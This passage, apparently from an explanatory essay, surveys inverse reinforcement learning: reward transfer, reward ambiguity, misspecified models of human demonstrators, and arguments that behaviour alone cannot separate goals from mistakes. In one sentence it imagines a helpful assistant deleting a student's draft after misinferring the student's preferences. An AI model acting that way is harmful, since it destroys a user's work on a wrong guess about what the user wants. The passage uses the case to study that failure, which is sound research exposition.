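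Restricting AIRL to state-only rewards lowered its scores when the surroundings didn't change. On the healthy ant, state-only AIRL scored 1,089, compared with 1,239 for the unrestricted version. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it scored 892, compared with 1,840. The true rewards in these simulators typically include a penalty for effort, which depends on the action, so a state-only reward can't represent them fully.

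Later work suggests that the transfer result is fragile. *f-IRL* (2020) repeated the disabled-ant test with code from the original study, but could not match AIRL's reported performance and quoted the published figure instead. With the reward from f-IRL's own method, the disabled ant did learn to crawl. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that transfer depends on the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. It compared two standard ones, PPO and SAC, on mazes and on ants with disabled or lengthened legs. Rewards that AIRL learned with PPO transferred well and worked best when SAC then trained the new policy, while rewards learned with SAC did poorly. The theorems assume that training reaches the ideal solution, and whether it does in practice seems to depend on details such as the choice of algorithm.

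### Choosing a reward when nothing else is known

Sometimes there is only one environment to observe, and no good reason to assume a state-only reward. The learner must then choose among rewards that fit equally well but recommend different actions in the new environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods into three groups:

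- Best-case methods pick any reward that fits and hope that it is the right one.
- Worst-case methods pick the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest.
- Average-case methods pick the policy with the smallest average loss over the rewards that fit.

The rewired rooms show how much the choice matters. Suppose a perfect optimiser switched in A and stayed in B before the rewiring, and the learner considers just two explanations. One gives a reward of 1 for being in B, and the other a reward of 1 for each of the old presses. With γ = 0.9, a learner that starts in A can lose the following amounts:

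| Presses after the rewiring | Loss if the goal is B | Loss if the goal is the presses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay" in A, "switch" in B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| "Switch" in A | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| "Stay" in both rooms | 4.26 | 5.26 | 4.76 |

A best-case method may choose either of the first two policies. If the learner must press the same button every time it is in a given room, a worst-case method chooses the third policy, which moves the learner back and forth between the rooms. An average-case method narrowly favours continuing to press "switch" in A. But if the reward for being in B were 2 instead of 1, it would choose going to B, and a perfect optimiser's behaviour can't show which number is right.

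Averages therefore depend on which rewards the learner includes and how it weights them. A common approach, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed, gives equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this still makes some policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any behaviour. In the original two rooms, with a separate reward for each button in each room, always heading for A and always heading for B each have a probability of about 34 per cent. The probability is 29 per cent for pressing "switch" in both rooms and only 3 per cent for pressing "stay" in both.

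Lazzati and Metelli instead weight the rewards so that every deterministic policy is equally likely in advance. They then plan with the centroid, the average of all the rewards within a bounded part of the feasible set. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average value over many rewards equals its value under their average. Planning with the centroid therefore gives the same policy as minimising the average loss. They derive explicit formulas for the centroid under three models of behaviour, including perfect optimisation and softmax-rationality, and show how to estimate it efficiently from demonstrations.

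Their method avoids choosing a single reward arbitrarily and avoids the heavy computation that worst-case methods require. But its weights are still an assumption. Someone who knows that people rarely care which button they press, for example, has good reason not to treat all policies as equally likely.

More demonstrations in the same environment help only up to a point. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) represents each demonstrator by a set of linear constraints on the reward. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of feasible rewards but never enlarge it. However, a reward that is the same everywhere satisfies every demonstrator's constraints, so the learner still needs some other way to exclude it.

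### Dynamic discrete choice

Economists have faced the same problem for decades. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when government policy changes, so a statistical summary of past decisions can be a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. Economists use dynamic discrete choice models to try to solve this by inferring the preferences behind the decisions. Rawat and Rust liken summarising behaviour to behaviour cloning, and inferring preferences to inverse reinforcement learning.

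Denmark's tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world. Because the tax had changed little, past data could not show directly what a lower one would do. In 2022 Gillingham and colleagues estimated people's preferences from how they bought, kept and sold cars under the existing tax, then used these preferences to simulate alternatives. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on petrol could make most Danes better off, increase tax revenue and reduce carbon emissions.

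Dynamic discrete choice models usually lead to the same softmax policy as maximum causal entropy, and they leave the reward ambiguous in the same way. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that potential shaping leaves their choice probabilities unchanged. The paper also takes the discount factor as known, since identifying it from choices requires further assumptions or data.

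Economists often settle on one reward by using the normalisation described earlier, in which doing nothing earns zero in every state. This choice can change the model's predictions, unlike the choice of where to put zero on a thermometer.

Suppose an economist applies it to the two rooms and sets the reward for "stay" to zero in both. For the softmax-rational demonstrator, the formula then gives 21.97 for pressing "switch" in A and −21.97 for pressing it in B. This reward fits the observed behaviour perfectly. But after the rewiring, it predicts that the demonstrator will press "switch" in A almost every time and remain there. That prediction is wrong if the demonstrator really cares about being in B, because setting "stay" to zero in both rooms assumes that the demonstrator has no preference between sitting in A and sitting in B.

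Other predictions don't depend on the normalisation. If the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same, every reward that fits the behaviour predicts the same response when a known payment is added. With a charge of 1 for each press of "switch", for instance, they all predict that the demonstrator will leave A on 88 per cent of its presses there and stay in B on 98 per cent of its presses there. Their predictions also match if one of several options is removed. So if a car tax changes only what people pay, its predicted effect on their choices is the same under any normalisation. The effect of a policy that changes how quickly cars wear out is riskier to predict, because the policy alters the dynamics.

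Economists can sometimes base the normalisation on data instead of convention. For medical decisions, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests setting the average reward in each state from historical data on patients' outcomes, which doctors' choices alone could not provide.

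## What goes wrong when the assumptions about the demonstrator are false?

So far, the observer has had a correct model of how the demonstrator chooses, but with real people the model is never quite right. People discount the future inconsistently and misjudge risks, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite evidence that data from people differ detectably from data generated with the standard models. Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed and the actual link from reward to behaviour. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever remove it completely, except perhaps in very narrow domains, so it matters how far a slightly wrong model can distort the inferred reward.

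### Errors that rescale the reward and errors that distort it

In the two-room world, a softmax-rational demonstrator reached B on 90 per cent of its moves. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, this implied that B was worth 2.44 more than A. Observers who assume other values get other answers:

| Assumed discount factor | Assumed temperature | Estimated R(B) − R(A) |
|---|---|---|
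| 0.9 | 1 | 2.44 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4.39 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 2.22 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 4.88 |

All four observers conclude that B is better, and the rewards they infer rank every policy in the same order. The errors matter only if the learner has to weigh being in B against something else, such as a penalty for pressing "switch".

A wrong discount factor does more damage when rewards arrive at different times. Suppose a demonstrator with γ = 0.5 can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 4 after three steps. The later reward is worth only 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5 now, so the demonstrator takes the 1. An observer who knows the value of the first reward but assumes γ = 0.99 concludes that the later reward r satisfies 0.99³ × r ≤ 1. That limits r to about 1.03, which rules out the true value of 4. If the observer later chooses for the demonstrator between two of the first reward and one of the second, with no delay for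 either, it will pick the first option, and the demonstrator will get 2 instead of 4.

More data would not correct this. A softmax-rational demonstrator with a temperature of 1 would take the immediate reward 62 per cent of the time, and with enough observations the observer's estimate of the later reward would settle at 0.52. But the size of the error depends on how wrong the assumed discount factor is. An observer who assumed 0.51 when the true value was 0.5 would estimate 3.77.

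### How people depart from the standard models

Every method so far has assumed exponential discounting, under which preferences don't change just because time passes. An exponential discounter who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days will still prefer to wait when day 30 arrives, but people often take the $100. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models this with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward at delay d by 1 + kd. With k = 1 and delays in days, the $100 is worth 3.23 and the $110 is worth 3.44 on day 0, but on day 30 they are worth 100 and 55.

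Evans and colleagues distinguish naive agents, which expect their future selves to share their present preferences, from sophisticated ones, which foresee that their preferences will change. Suppose a doughnut is worth 4 and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 8, with k = 1. The direct route to the café passes the doughnut shop after three steps and reaches the café after five. At the start, the discounted value of the café is 8/6 ≈ 1.33 and that of the doughnut is 4/4 = 1, so a naive agent sets off for the café. At the shop door, the café's value is 8/3 ≈ 2.67 and the doughnut's is 4, so the agent eats a doughnut. An observer who assumes exponential discounting is likely to conclude that the agent prefers doughnuts. A sophisticated agent takes a six-step route around the shop, which looks to the same observer like a mistake or a preference for the longer walk.

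False beliefs can reverse the inferred goal. Suppose the demonstrator wants to be in B but wrongly believes the two buttons are wired the other way round. It presses "stay" in A to get to B, and "switch" in B to remain there. Nine moves in ten end in A, and an observer who assumes the demonstrator knows the wiring infers that A is worth 2.44 more than B. Real misconceptions are usually milder. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) cites research showing that people underestimate inertia when they predict how objects move, and overestimate their control over random events.

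The observer can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator had. A diner who orders fish may have wanted the steak, which had sold out. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies this kind of error and, according to Skalse and Abate, shows that its consequences are catastrophic in some cases.

Even an observer with the right model of choice will infer the wrong reward if the set of candidate rewards leaves out something the demonstrator cares about. The demonstrator from the previous section heads for B on 80 per cent of its moves from A and 90 per cent of its moves from B. It behaves this way if the reward for B is 1.70 higher than for A and each press of "switch" reduces its reward by 0.41. Over a long run, 89 per cent of its moves end in B. An observer who assumes that only the room matters mistakes some of the dislike of pressing "switch" for a liking for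 B, and so estimates that the reward for B is 2.31 higher.

This observer predicts the original behaviour fairly well, but does much worse if someone rewires the buttons as in earlier sections, so that the demonstrator must press "switch" to stay in B. The observer still predicts that the demonstrator will stay in B on 89 per cent of its moves there, but the true figure falls to 71 per cent.

Adding features is not always a simple fix, because badly chosen features can skew the learned reward towards the states and actions they favour (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*).

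Demonstrators may also still be learning what they like. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before finding out that they like thrillers, and an observer who assumes every choice is informed will count the genres they tried and disliked as preferences.

### Which errors each model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which mistaken assumptions about the demonstrator still leave the inferred reward good enough. The observer assumes that the demonstrator's planner, which the paper calls a behavioural model, is f, when it is really g. If the true reward is R*, the observer sees the policy g(R*) and infers some reward R for which f(R) = g(R*). For f to be robust to g, every such R must be equivalent to R*. The definition also requires that the observer would infer an equivalent reward if f were correct, and that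 g never produces a policy that is impossible under f.

"Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same best policies, or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order:

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimiser | None | None |
| Softmax, with perfect behaviour assumed afterwards | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Wrong temperature only |
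| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Wrong temperature only |

The second row is the version of softmax-rationality that Ramachandran and Amir used. Suppose the demonstrator picks the better of two actions 90 per cent of the time, however much is at stake. The observer correctly identifies the better action in every state, but infers the same difference in value for a trivial choice as for a vital one. The inferred reward is good enough for finding the best policy in the same environment, but not for comparing two mediocre policies.

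Maximum causal entropy is less tolerant because its soft values are higher for states with many options. With a temperature of 1, a state with ten actions worth 0 each has a soft value of ln 10 ≈ 2.30, while a state with one action worth 1 has a soft value of 1. A demonstrator that fits this model may therefore choose the worse state more often than the better one.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics if any reward is allowed. A wrong discount factor was harmless in the first table because the reward there could depend only on the room. Without that restriction, the observer can add potential shaping, which cancels out only under the discount factor used to construct it.

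Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor γ of 0.9, but the true value is 0.89. The observer's reward might include a shaping term with a potential of 1,000 in A and 0 in B. Moving from B to A then earns about 900, and each further step in A brings a penalty of about 100. With γ = 0.9, the discounted penalties add up to 900 and cancel the gain. With γ = 0.89, they add up to only 809, so moving to A and staying there yields a net gain of 91. The demonstrator's real preference for B is worth only about 20 over the same period, so anyone who plans with this reward and the correct discount factor will go to A, the wrong room.

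Restricting the set of rewards can remove such cases. For example, Skalse and Abate say that if only one transition is rewarded, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. This is true if actions have no random outcomes. Otherwise, an agent that discounts heavily may prefer a quick gamble on the reward to a slow but certain route. A restriction also helps only if the true reward satisfies it, as the dislike of pressing "switch" showed.

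### Can a small error in the model cause a large error in the reward?

The 2022 results only distinguish equivalent rewards from non-equivalent ones, so they do not show whether a nearly correct model of the demonstrator gives a nearly correct reward. To answer this, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, need a measure of how different two rewards are. Comparing the numbers directly would not work, because multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes the numbers greatly without changing how it ranks policies, and rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for the same event have opposite effects even though the numbers are close.

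Their measure first removes differences that don't affect how a reward ranks policies. It replaces each reward with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and redistribution, then rescales the result to length 1. The distance between two rewards is half the distance between these standardised versions. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A small distance also limits how much an agent can lose under one reward by following the other.

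By this measure, a wrong temperature causes no error. But any error in the discount factor, however small, leaves some pairs of true and inferred rewards at least 0.5 apart, provided actions affect what happens next. The same is true of any error in the dynamics. To explain the result about dynamics, Skalse and Abate describe a grid on which an agent that presses "right" may slip, moving straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for each of these movements, and another might give −1 for the straight movement and 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1 per press, so behaviour on the slippery grid cannot distinguish them. If the agent never slipped, pressing "right" would earn 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

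A further theorem shows that a small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking if the behavioural model is continuous, as both softmax models are. In the two rooms, a demonstrator that prefers B by 0.01 reaches it on 50.2 per cent of its moves, and one that prefers A by 0.01 reaches B on 49.8 per cent. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this is not very worrying when the demonstrator has only a slight preference. But requiring a minimum reward size doesn't remove the problem, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping.

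These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of rewards makes a model fail the test. They show that a nearly correct model does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, but large errors may still be rare.

Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion under stronger assumptions. They describe the reward by a few parameters θ and assume that correct inference would give a single answer. They measure error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, and error in the model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's real and assumed choice probabilities.

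Their first theorem shows that for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, there is a possible demonstrator whose choice probabilities are as close as desired to the assumed ones in every state, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. In their example, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1. High numbers earn more when θ is close to 1, and low numbers when θ is close to 0. The demonstrator follows the softmax rule, except that when θ is almost 0 it hugely overvalues a tiny interval around one number. If that number is 1 and is the only choice observed, the observer infers that θ is close to 1 when it is almost 0. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the demonstrator must overvalue exactly the actions in the data.

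The positive theorem assumes that the policies are strongly log-concave, which means that the log probability of each action curves downwards by at least some amount c as the reward parameters change. On average over datasets,

squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × (divergence between the real and assumed policies)

The bound is easiest to explain with unlimited data. At the true parameters, the assumed model fits worse than a perfect model by exactly the divergence. The observer picks the parameters that fit best, which can't fit better than a perfect model, so the gap in fit between the true parameters and the chosen ones is at most the divergence. Log-concavity implies that this gap is also at least c/2 times the squared distance between them, so the squared distance is at most 2/c times the divergence.

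The bound is weaker when c is smaller. In the two rooms, if the preference for B can be strong enough to bring the demonstrator there on 99 per cent of its moves, c is only about 0.008. A divergence of 0.01 then allows an error of up to about 1.6, compared with a typical reward difference of 2.44. The guarantee is weaker for more reliable demonstrators because their behaviour changes less with the size of their reward.

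Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary situations. In one small grid, going up leads to a choice between rewards of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the probability of going up falls and then rises as θ increases.

Skalse and Abate object that usually no single reward fits best, and that nobody knows how often strong log-concavity holds. The two sets of results don't contradict each other. In the delayed-reward example, only one number was unknown, and a discount factor of 0.51 instead of 0.5 did little harm. Small errors in the assumed model become dangerous when the set of candidate rewards is large enough to contain terms that cancel under that model but not under the true one.

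### What happened in experiments

Hong and colleagues tested simulated biases on three small grids. The demonstrator could take a nearby reward of 1 or a longer route past lava to a goal worth 3, and it slipped in an unintended direction on 30 per cent of moves. The observer assumed the demonstrator was softmax-rational and had to infer the value of the goal. The researchers varied how far the demonstrator underestimated the chance of slipping, or how short-sighted it was. In both cases, small differences in policy went with small errors in the inferred reward.

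They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position by watching simulated demonstrators who either misjudged the power of the engines or had not finished learning to play.

To test the effect of real human mistakes, the researchers recorded ten people playing and trained a cloned policy on their combined games. The players tended to compensate too little for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer modelled the players as a mixture of near-optimal play and the cloned policy. As the share of the cloned policy rose, the error in the inferred position fell, and there was no sign that a small remaining error in the model could make the inference badly wrong.

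This is encouraging for problems with one unknown number, the only kind the experiments tested. The mixture also moved the human model in exactly the right direction, whereas a researcher who adds a plausible bias might make the model worse.

### Modelling a known bias

If the observer knows which bias a demonstrator has, it can build that bias into the planner. Evans and colleagues do this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting together. They describe an agent by its preferences, its beliefs, its discount rate k, the randomness of its choices, and whether it is naive, sophisticated or free of time inconsistency. They give each of these a prior and use Bayes' rule to update them all from the agent's path.

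Inferring goals from behaviour often produces several explanations, each with a probability. When an agent takes a longer route past a closed noodle shop, it may be avoiding the doughnut shop, or it may want noodles and not know that the noodle shop is closed. How much it values noodles matters only under the second explanation.

In another example, the agent ate doughnuts on two occasions and went to the café on one. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and a higher probability if the prior made very random behaviour less likely. When 120 people judged similar paths, they gave their highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. These ratings support the claim that the model's reasoning about others resembles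 people's, but they can't show that the inferred preferences are correct, because the agents were fictional.

A bias that the observer understands can even make inference easier. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a hole lies near two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so the observer learns nothing about them from the move. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one is larger. According to Hong and colleagues, the same work found that an observer who knows the type of irrationality can make better inferences than one who watches a perfect optimiser.

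An observer who assumes the wrong bias can infer the wrong goal. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting to finish in two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline despite several late nights. An observer who explains this behaviour by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night. An assistant with that belief, trying to help, might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

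### Demonstrators who are unskilled or still learning

Sometimes the observer knows roughly how good a demonstrator is, but not what kind of mistakes it makes. Kim and colleagues ask the user to set a limit on how far each demonstrator's performance may fall short of the best possible. Their method keeps every reward consistent with all of these limits, without assuming softmax-rationality or any other pattern of mistakes.

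Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards come close to those of an unseen perfect demonstrator in either of two cases. In the first, some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and the stated limits are small. The second requires no near-optimal demonstrator, but the demonstrators must vary enough to rule out each seriously wrong reward. They also construct datasets on which maximum entropy and a method based on ranking the demonstrators keep a fixed error, even as the first guarantee becomes as tight as desired. Maximum likelihood tends to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, including their common mistakes. Experiments on a grid and on fine-tuning a language model agreed with the theory.

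But the stated limits have to be true. Suppose the reward is 0 in state A and 1 in state B, and the demonstrator starts in A. With γ = 0.9, it can spend up to 90 per cent of its discounted time in B. If it spends only 60 per cent there, it falls short of the optimum by 0.3. A stated limit of 0.1 would then rule out the true reward, and a very large limit would rule out almost no rewards at all.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves what an observer can and can't infer from a demonstrator who improves over time. The learner sees its rewards, but the observer sees only the learner's actions. A learner is "no-regret" if its average loss per step, compared with the best fixed policy, shrinks to zero. When there is a single repeated choice, the observer can assume that the learner's last action was the best one. The observer's total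 loss is then at most the learner's total loss plus 1. No method can guarantee finding out how much better the best action is, since a no-regret learner may settle on it whether the advantage is large or small.

The other kind of learner is softmax-rational with respect to its own estimates of the rewards, which gradually become correct. The observer can recover the size of the rewards from how often the learner has taken each action. Suppose a person chooses between two restaurants at random for the first 100 visits, and then picks the better one 90 per cent of the time. With a temperature of 1, the true difference in reward is ln 9 ≈ 2.20. The observer's estimate is typically 1.82 after 1,000 visits and 2.15 after 10,000, because the random visits make up a shrinking share of the total. The method requires the observer to know the temperature and the sum of the rewards.

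Sivakumar and colleagues infer an agent's rewards from how its policy changes as it learns. This works because the agent's simple reinforcement learning algorithm makes an action more probable in proportion to the reward that follows it. To estimate these changes from few runs, the observer groups successive runs into bundles and clones one policy from each. Larger bundles reduce sampling error but mix policies that differ more. The method recovered the reward in simple motion-planning tasks, but the observer has to know the agent's learning algorithm and learning rate. With a human learner, the observer would have to assume both, and could be wrong.

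### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the demonstrator's planner from its behaviour, so that they would not have to specify the bias in advance. This is impossible even with unlimited data if the planner can be anything, as the next section explains. They therefore assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that the observer knows the true reward in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

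The planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward and produces a policy. Its structure imitates the repeated calculations that solve Bellman's equation, but training can change the details. When some rewards are known, the method has two steps:

1. Adjust the network until it turns the known rewards into the demonstrator's observed policies.
2. Fix the network and adjust the unknown rewards until it reproduces the policies in the remaining tasks.

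When no rewards are known, the method learns the planner and the rewards together and keeps the planner close to an optimal one. Without this constraint, it could explain an agent that pursues a goal perfectly as one that tries to avoid the goal and always fails.

The researchers tested this on grids with simulated demonstrators, including naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, agents that were over- or underconfident about where their moves would lead, and short-sighted agents. Learning the planner could produce better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network was only an approximate planner, and the harm from this inaccuracy far outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, even when the true reward was known in some tasks. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the demonstrator did better. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable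 future, observers will need to combine learning from data with what psychologists know about human biases.

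## Can a preference for simple explanations separate goals from mistakes?

Shah and colleagues could learn a demonstrator's planner only because they assumed something about it, for example that it was close to optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that observing behaviour can never remove the need for such an assumption. They also argue that the most natural general-purpose assumption, that simple explanations are more likely to be true, is not enough to separate what a person wants from the mistakes the person makes.

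### One policy, many explanations

In this setup, the planner p contains all of a person's skill, biases and errors, and p(R) is the policy it produces from a reward R. The observer knows the environment's dynamics and the person's complete policy π, so further observation would add no information. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π, and the observer has to choose among the compatible pairs.

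Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is short, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return that policy. So without an assumption about the planner, behaviour cannot rule out any reward.

In the two-room world, the demonstrator presses "switch" in A and "stay" in B. All these pairs predict exactly that:

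| Planner | Reward | What the demonstrator would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best policy | 1 in B, 0 in A | Wants to be in B and gets there |
| Picks the worst policy | −1 in B, 0 in A | Wants to avoid B and always fails |
| Ignores the reward | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing and presses from habit |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for each of the two observed presses, 0 for the others | Likes those presses for their own sake |
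| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each of the two observed presses, 0 for the others | Dislikes those presses and always makes them |

Watching a perfect optimiser in enough different environments reveals its reward up to scale and an added constant, but this doesn't work when the planner is unknown. Suppose someone rewires the buttons and the demonstrator changes its presses so that it still ends up in B. It evidently doesn't care about the old presses, but an agent that wants to avoid B and always picks the worst policy would also end up in B. Adding more environments doesn't help, because the observer can treat them all as one large environment whose state includes a label for the current setting, and the theorem applies to that environment too.

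Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to Hume's claim that no description of what is implies what ought to be without a further premise. Bayesian methods also need a further premise, in the form of a prior over planners. The observer has to average over possible planners to calculate how probable the behaviour is under some reward, and the prior this requires cannot be inferred from the behaviour.

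### Half of the worst possible loss

Now suppose a machine has to act on the person's behalf without knowing the reward. The regret of its policy is the amount by which the policy's value falls short of the best attainable value, measured by the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues. If the true reward could be any function with values between −1 and 1, then for every policy π

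max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R))

Whatever the machine does, its regret under some possible reward is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

Let D be the largest possible regret, and suppose the policy π′ has this regret under the reward R. If the machine's policy has regret x under R, it is better than π′ by D − x. Under the opposite reward, −R, it is worse than π′ by the same amount, so its regret is at least D − x. Since x and D − x add up to D, the machine's policy has regret of at least D/2 under one of the two rewards.

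Suppose the reward in the two-room example depends only on the room, γ is 0.9 and the machine starts in A. The largest possible regret is 18, which occurs, for example, when B is worth 1 and A is worth −1. Going to B and staying there then has a value of −1 + 9 = 8, while staying in A has a value of −10. If the machine tosses a coin at the start to choose which room to settle in, its average value under this reward is −1, so its regret is 9. Under the opposite reward, its average value is 1 and the best attainable is 10, so its regret is also 9. No policy has a smaller worst-case regret.

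This is a worst-case bound. It implies that behaviour alone cannot rule out a loss of this size, but it doesn't make such a loss likely.

### Why the shortest explanation can be empty

Scientists routinely face problems in which infinitely many explanations fit the data, and they get good results by choosing simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this works here. They measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity K (the length of its shortest program), and show that three degenerate pairs are always close to the minimum. The last three rows of the table are examples:

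- an indifferent planner, which returns π for any reward, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with R_π, the reward that only restates the policy
- the negative of both, meaning a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the reward −R_π

Each takes only a few instructions to build from the policy. The indifferent planner is a wrapper that throws its input away. R_π compares an action with the one π would take, and the greedy planner is a loop that finds the largest number. The negative pair needs two minus signs more. So for some small constant c₁,

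K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c₁

As before, applying a planner to a reward adds little complexity, so for any compatible pair and another small constant c₂,

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₂

Together, the inequalities imply that a degenerate pair is at most c₁ + c₂ longer than the shortest compatible pair, however complicated the person is.

These pairs would be poor guides for a machine trying to help. Under the zero reward, it could do anything. Under R_π, it would copy the person, mistakes included, and under −R_π it would do anything except what the person does.

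### A twin with the opposite goal

A sensible account of a person has a more troublesome rival that gives them the opposite goal. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that first reverses the sign of the reward and then applies p. The pair (−p, −R) reverses the sign twice, so it produces the same policy as (p, R). If the sensible account is that someone wants to be healthy and sometimes gives in to temptation, the rival is that they want to be ill and are bad at it. Both accounts contain the same detail about when the person gives in, and their programs differ in length by only a couple of minus signs.

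The 100 by 100 grid shows that those signs mean little. One program might give −1 for every step before the goal and choose the path with the highest total. A second program gives 1 for every step and chooses the same path by seeking the lowest total, so it is one minus sign shorter. If the programmer had instead given 1 for reaching the goal, the program that seeks the highest total would have been the shorter one. If a learner picked the shortest program, its conclusion about whether the agent wants to reach the goal or avoid it would depend on how someone happened to write the rewards.

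### Does the argument depend on the language?

The result is false in some programming languages, because someone could design a language that gives the sensible pair a one-character program and its rivals very long ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which converting any compatible pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its twin, adds at most a small number of bits. Ordinary languages seem to qualify, since the conversions need little more than a loop, a comparison and a minus sign. What makes a language reasonable in general is an open question, but a language that favoured the sensible pair would already contain its designer's judgement about which pair is sensible.

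A larger weakness is that an explanation "nearly as short" as another can still be far less probable. In the usual formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability. The path-finding program for the grid took about 2,000 bits and the goal about 13. If the wrapper that turns this into a degenerate pair takes 100 bits, the prior odds favour the sensible account by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. The three degenerate pairs defeat Occam's razor only if a sensible account of a person is not the shortest way to generate that person's behaviour.

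Armstrong and Mindermann state this as a conjecture and support it with three informal arguments. The first is that a sensible account needs a lot of numerical detail about biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account has to specify the size of such effects in every situation, while under the degenerate pairs the person's shortfall is either always zero or the same at every step.

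They also argue that much of this detail is not in the behaviour. American and Indian participants in a 1984 study explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In work on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An observer has to settle questions like these to say which of someone's habits are mistakes. If a thousand independent yes-or-no questions of this kind remained open once the behaviour was known, describing the sensible account would take about a thousand more bits than describing the behaviour.

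Their last argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate goals from errors without finding one.

These arguments are inconclusive, because a sensible account can contain more information than the policy without needing a longer program. The shortest program for the policy also contains more information than the policy, since it specifies one of many ways to generate the behaviour. If that program happened to consist of a sensible planner and a sensible reward, the account would add no length. The failure to find a simple method is also weak evidence, since nobody has found the shortest program for a person's behaviour either.

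The conjecture is still plausible, because it would be a coincidence if the shortest program for a human brain were divided in this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that much alignment work assumes people approximately maximise a reward function. Christiano describes human decisions as the product of many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. But the twin with the opposite goal is a problem whether or not the conjecture is true. Even if the sensible pair were otherwise the shortest, its twin would be only a few bits longer, and on the grid it could be shorter.

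### Other kinds of simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, but a brain has to decide quickly. A measure that also counts computation need not exclude R_π. The greedy planner has to run π once for every action it considers, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a slightly longer planner avoids this. If it receives the reward as source code, it can recognise that the code merely contains π, run π once and return the result. The indifferent planner doesn't need this change because it only ever runs π. The twin isn't excluded either, because reversing two signs takes almost no time.

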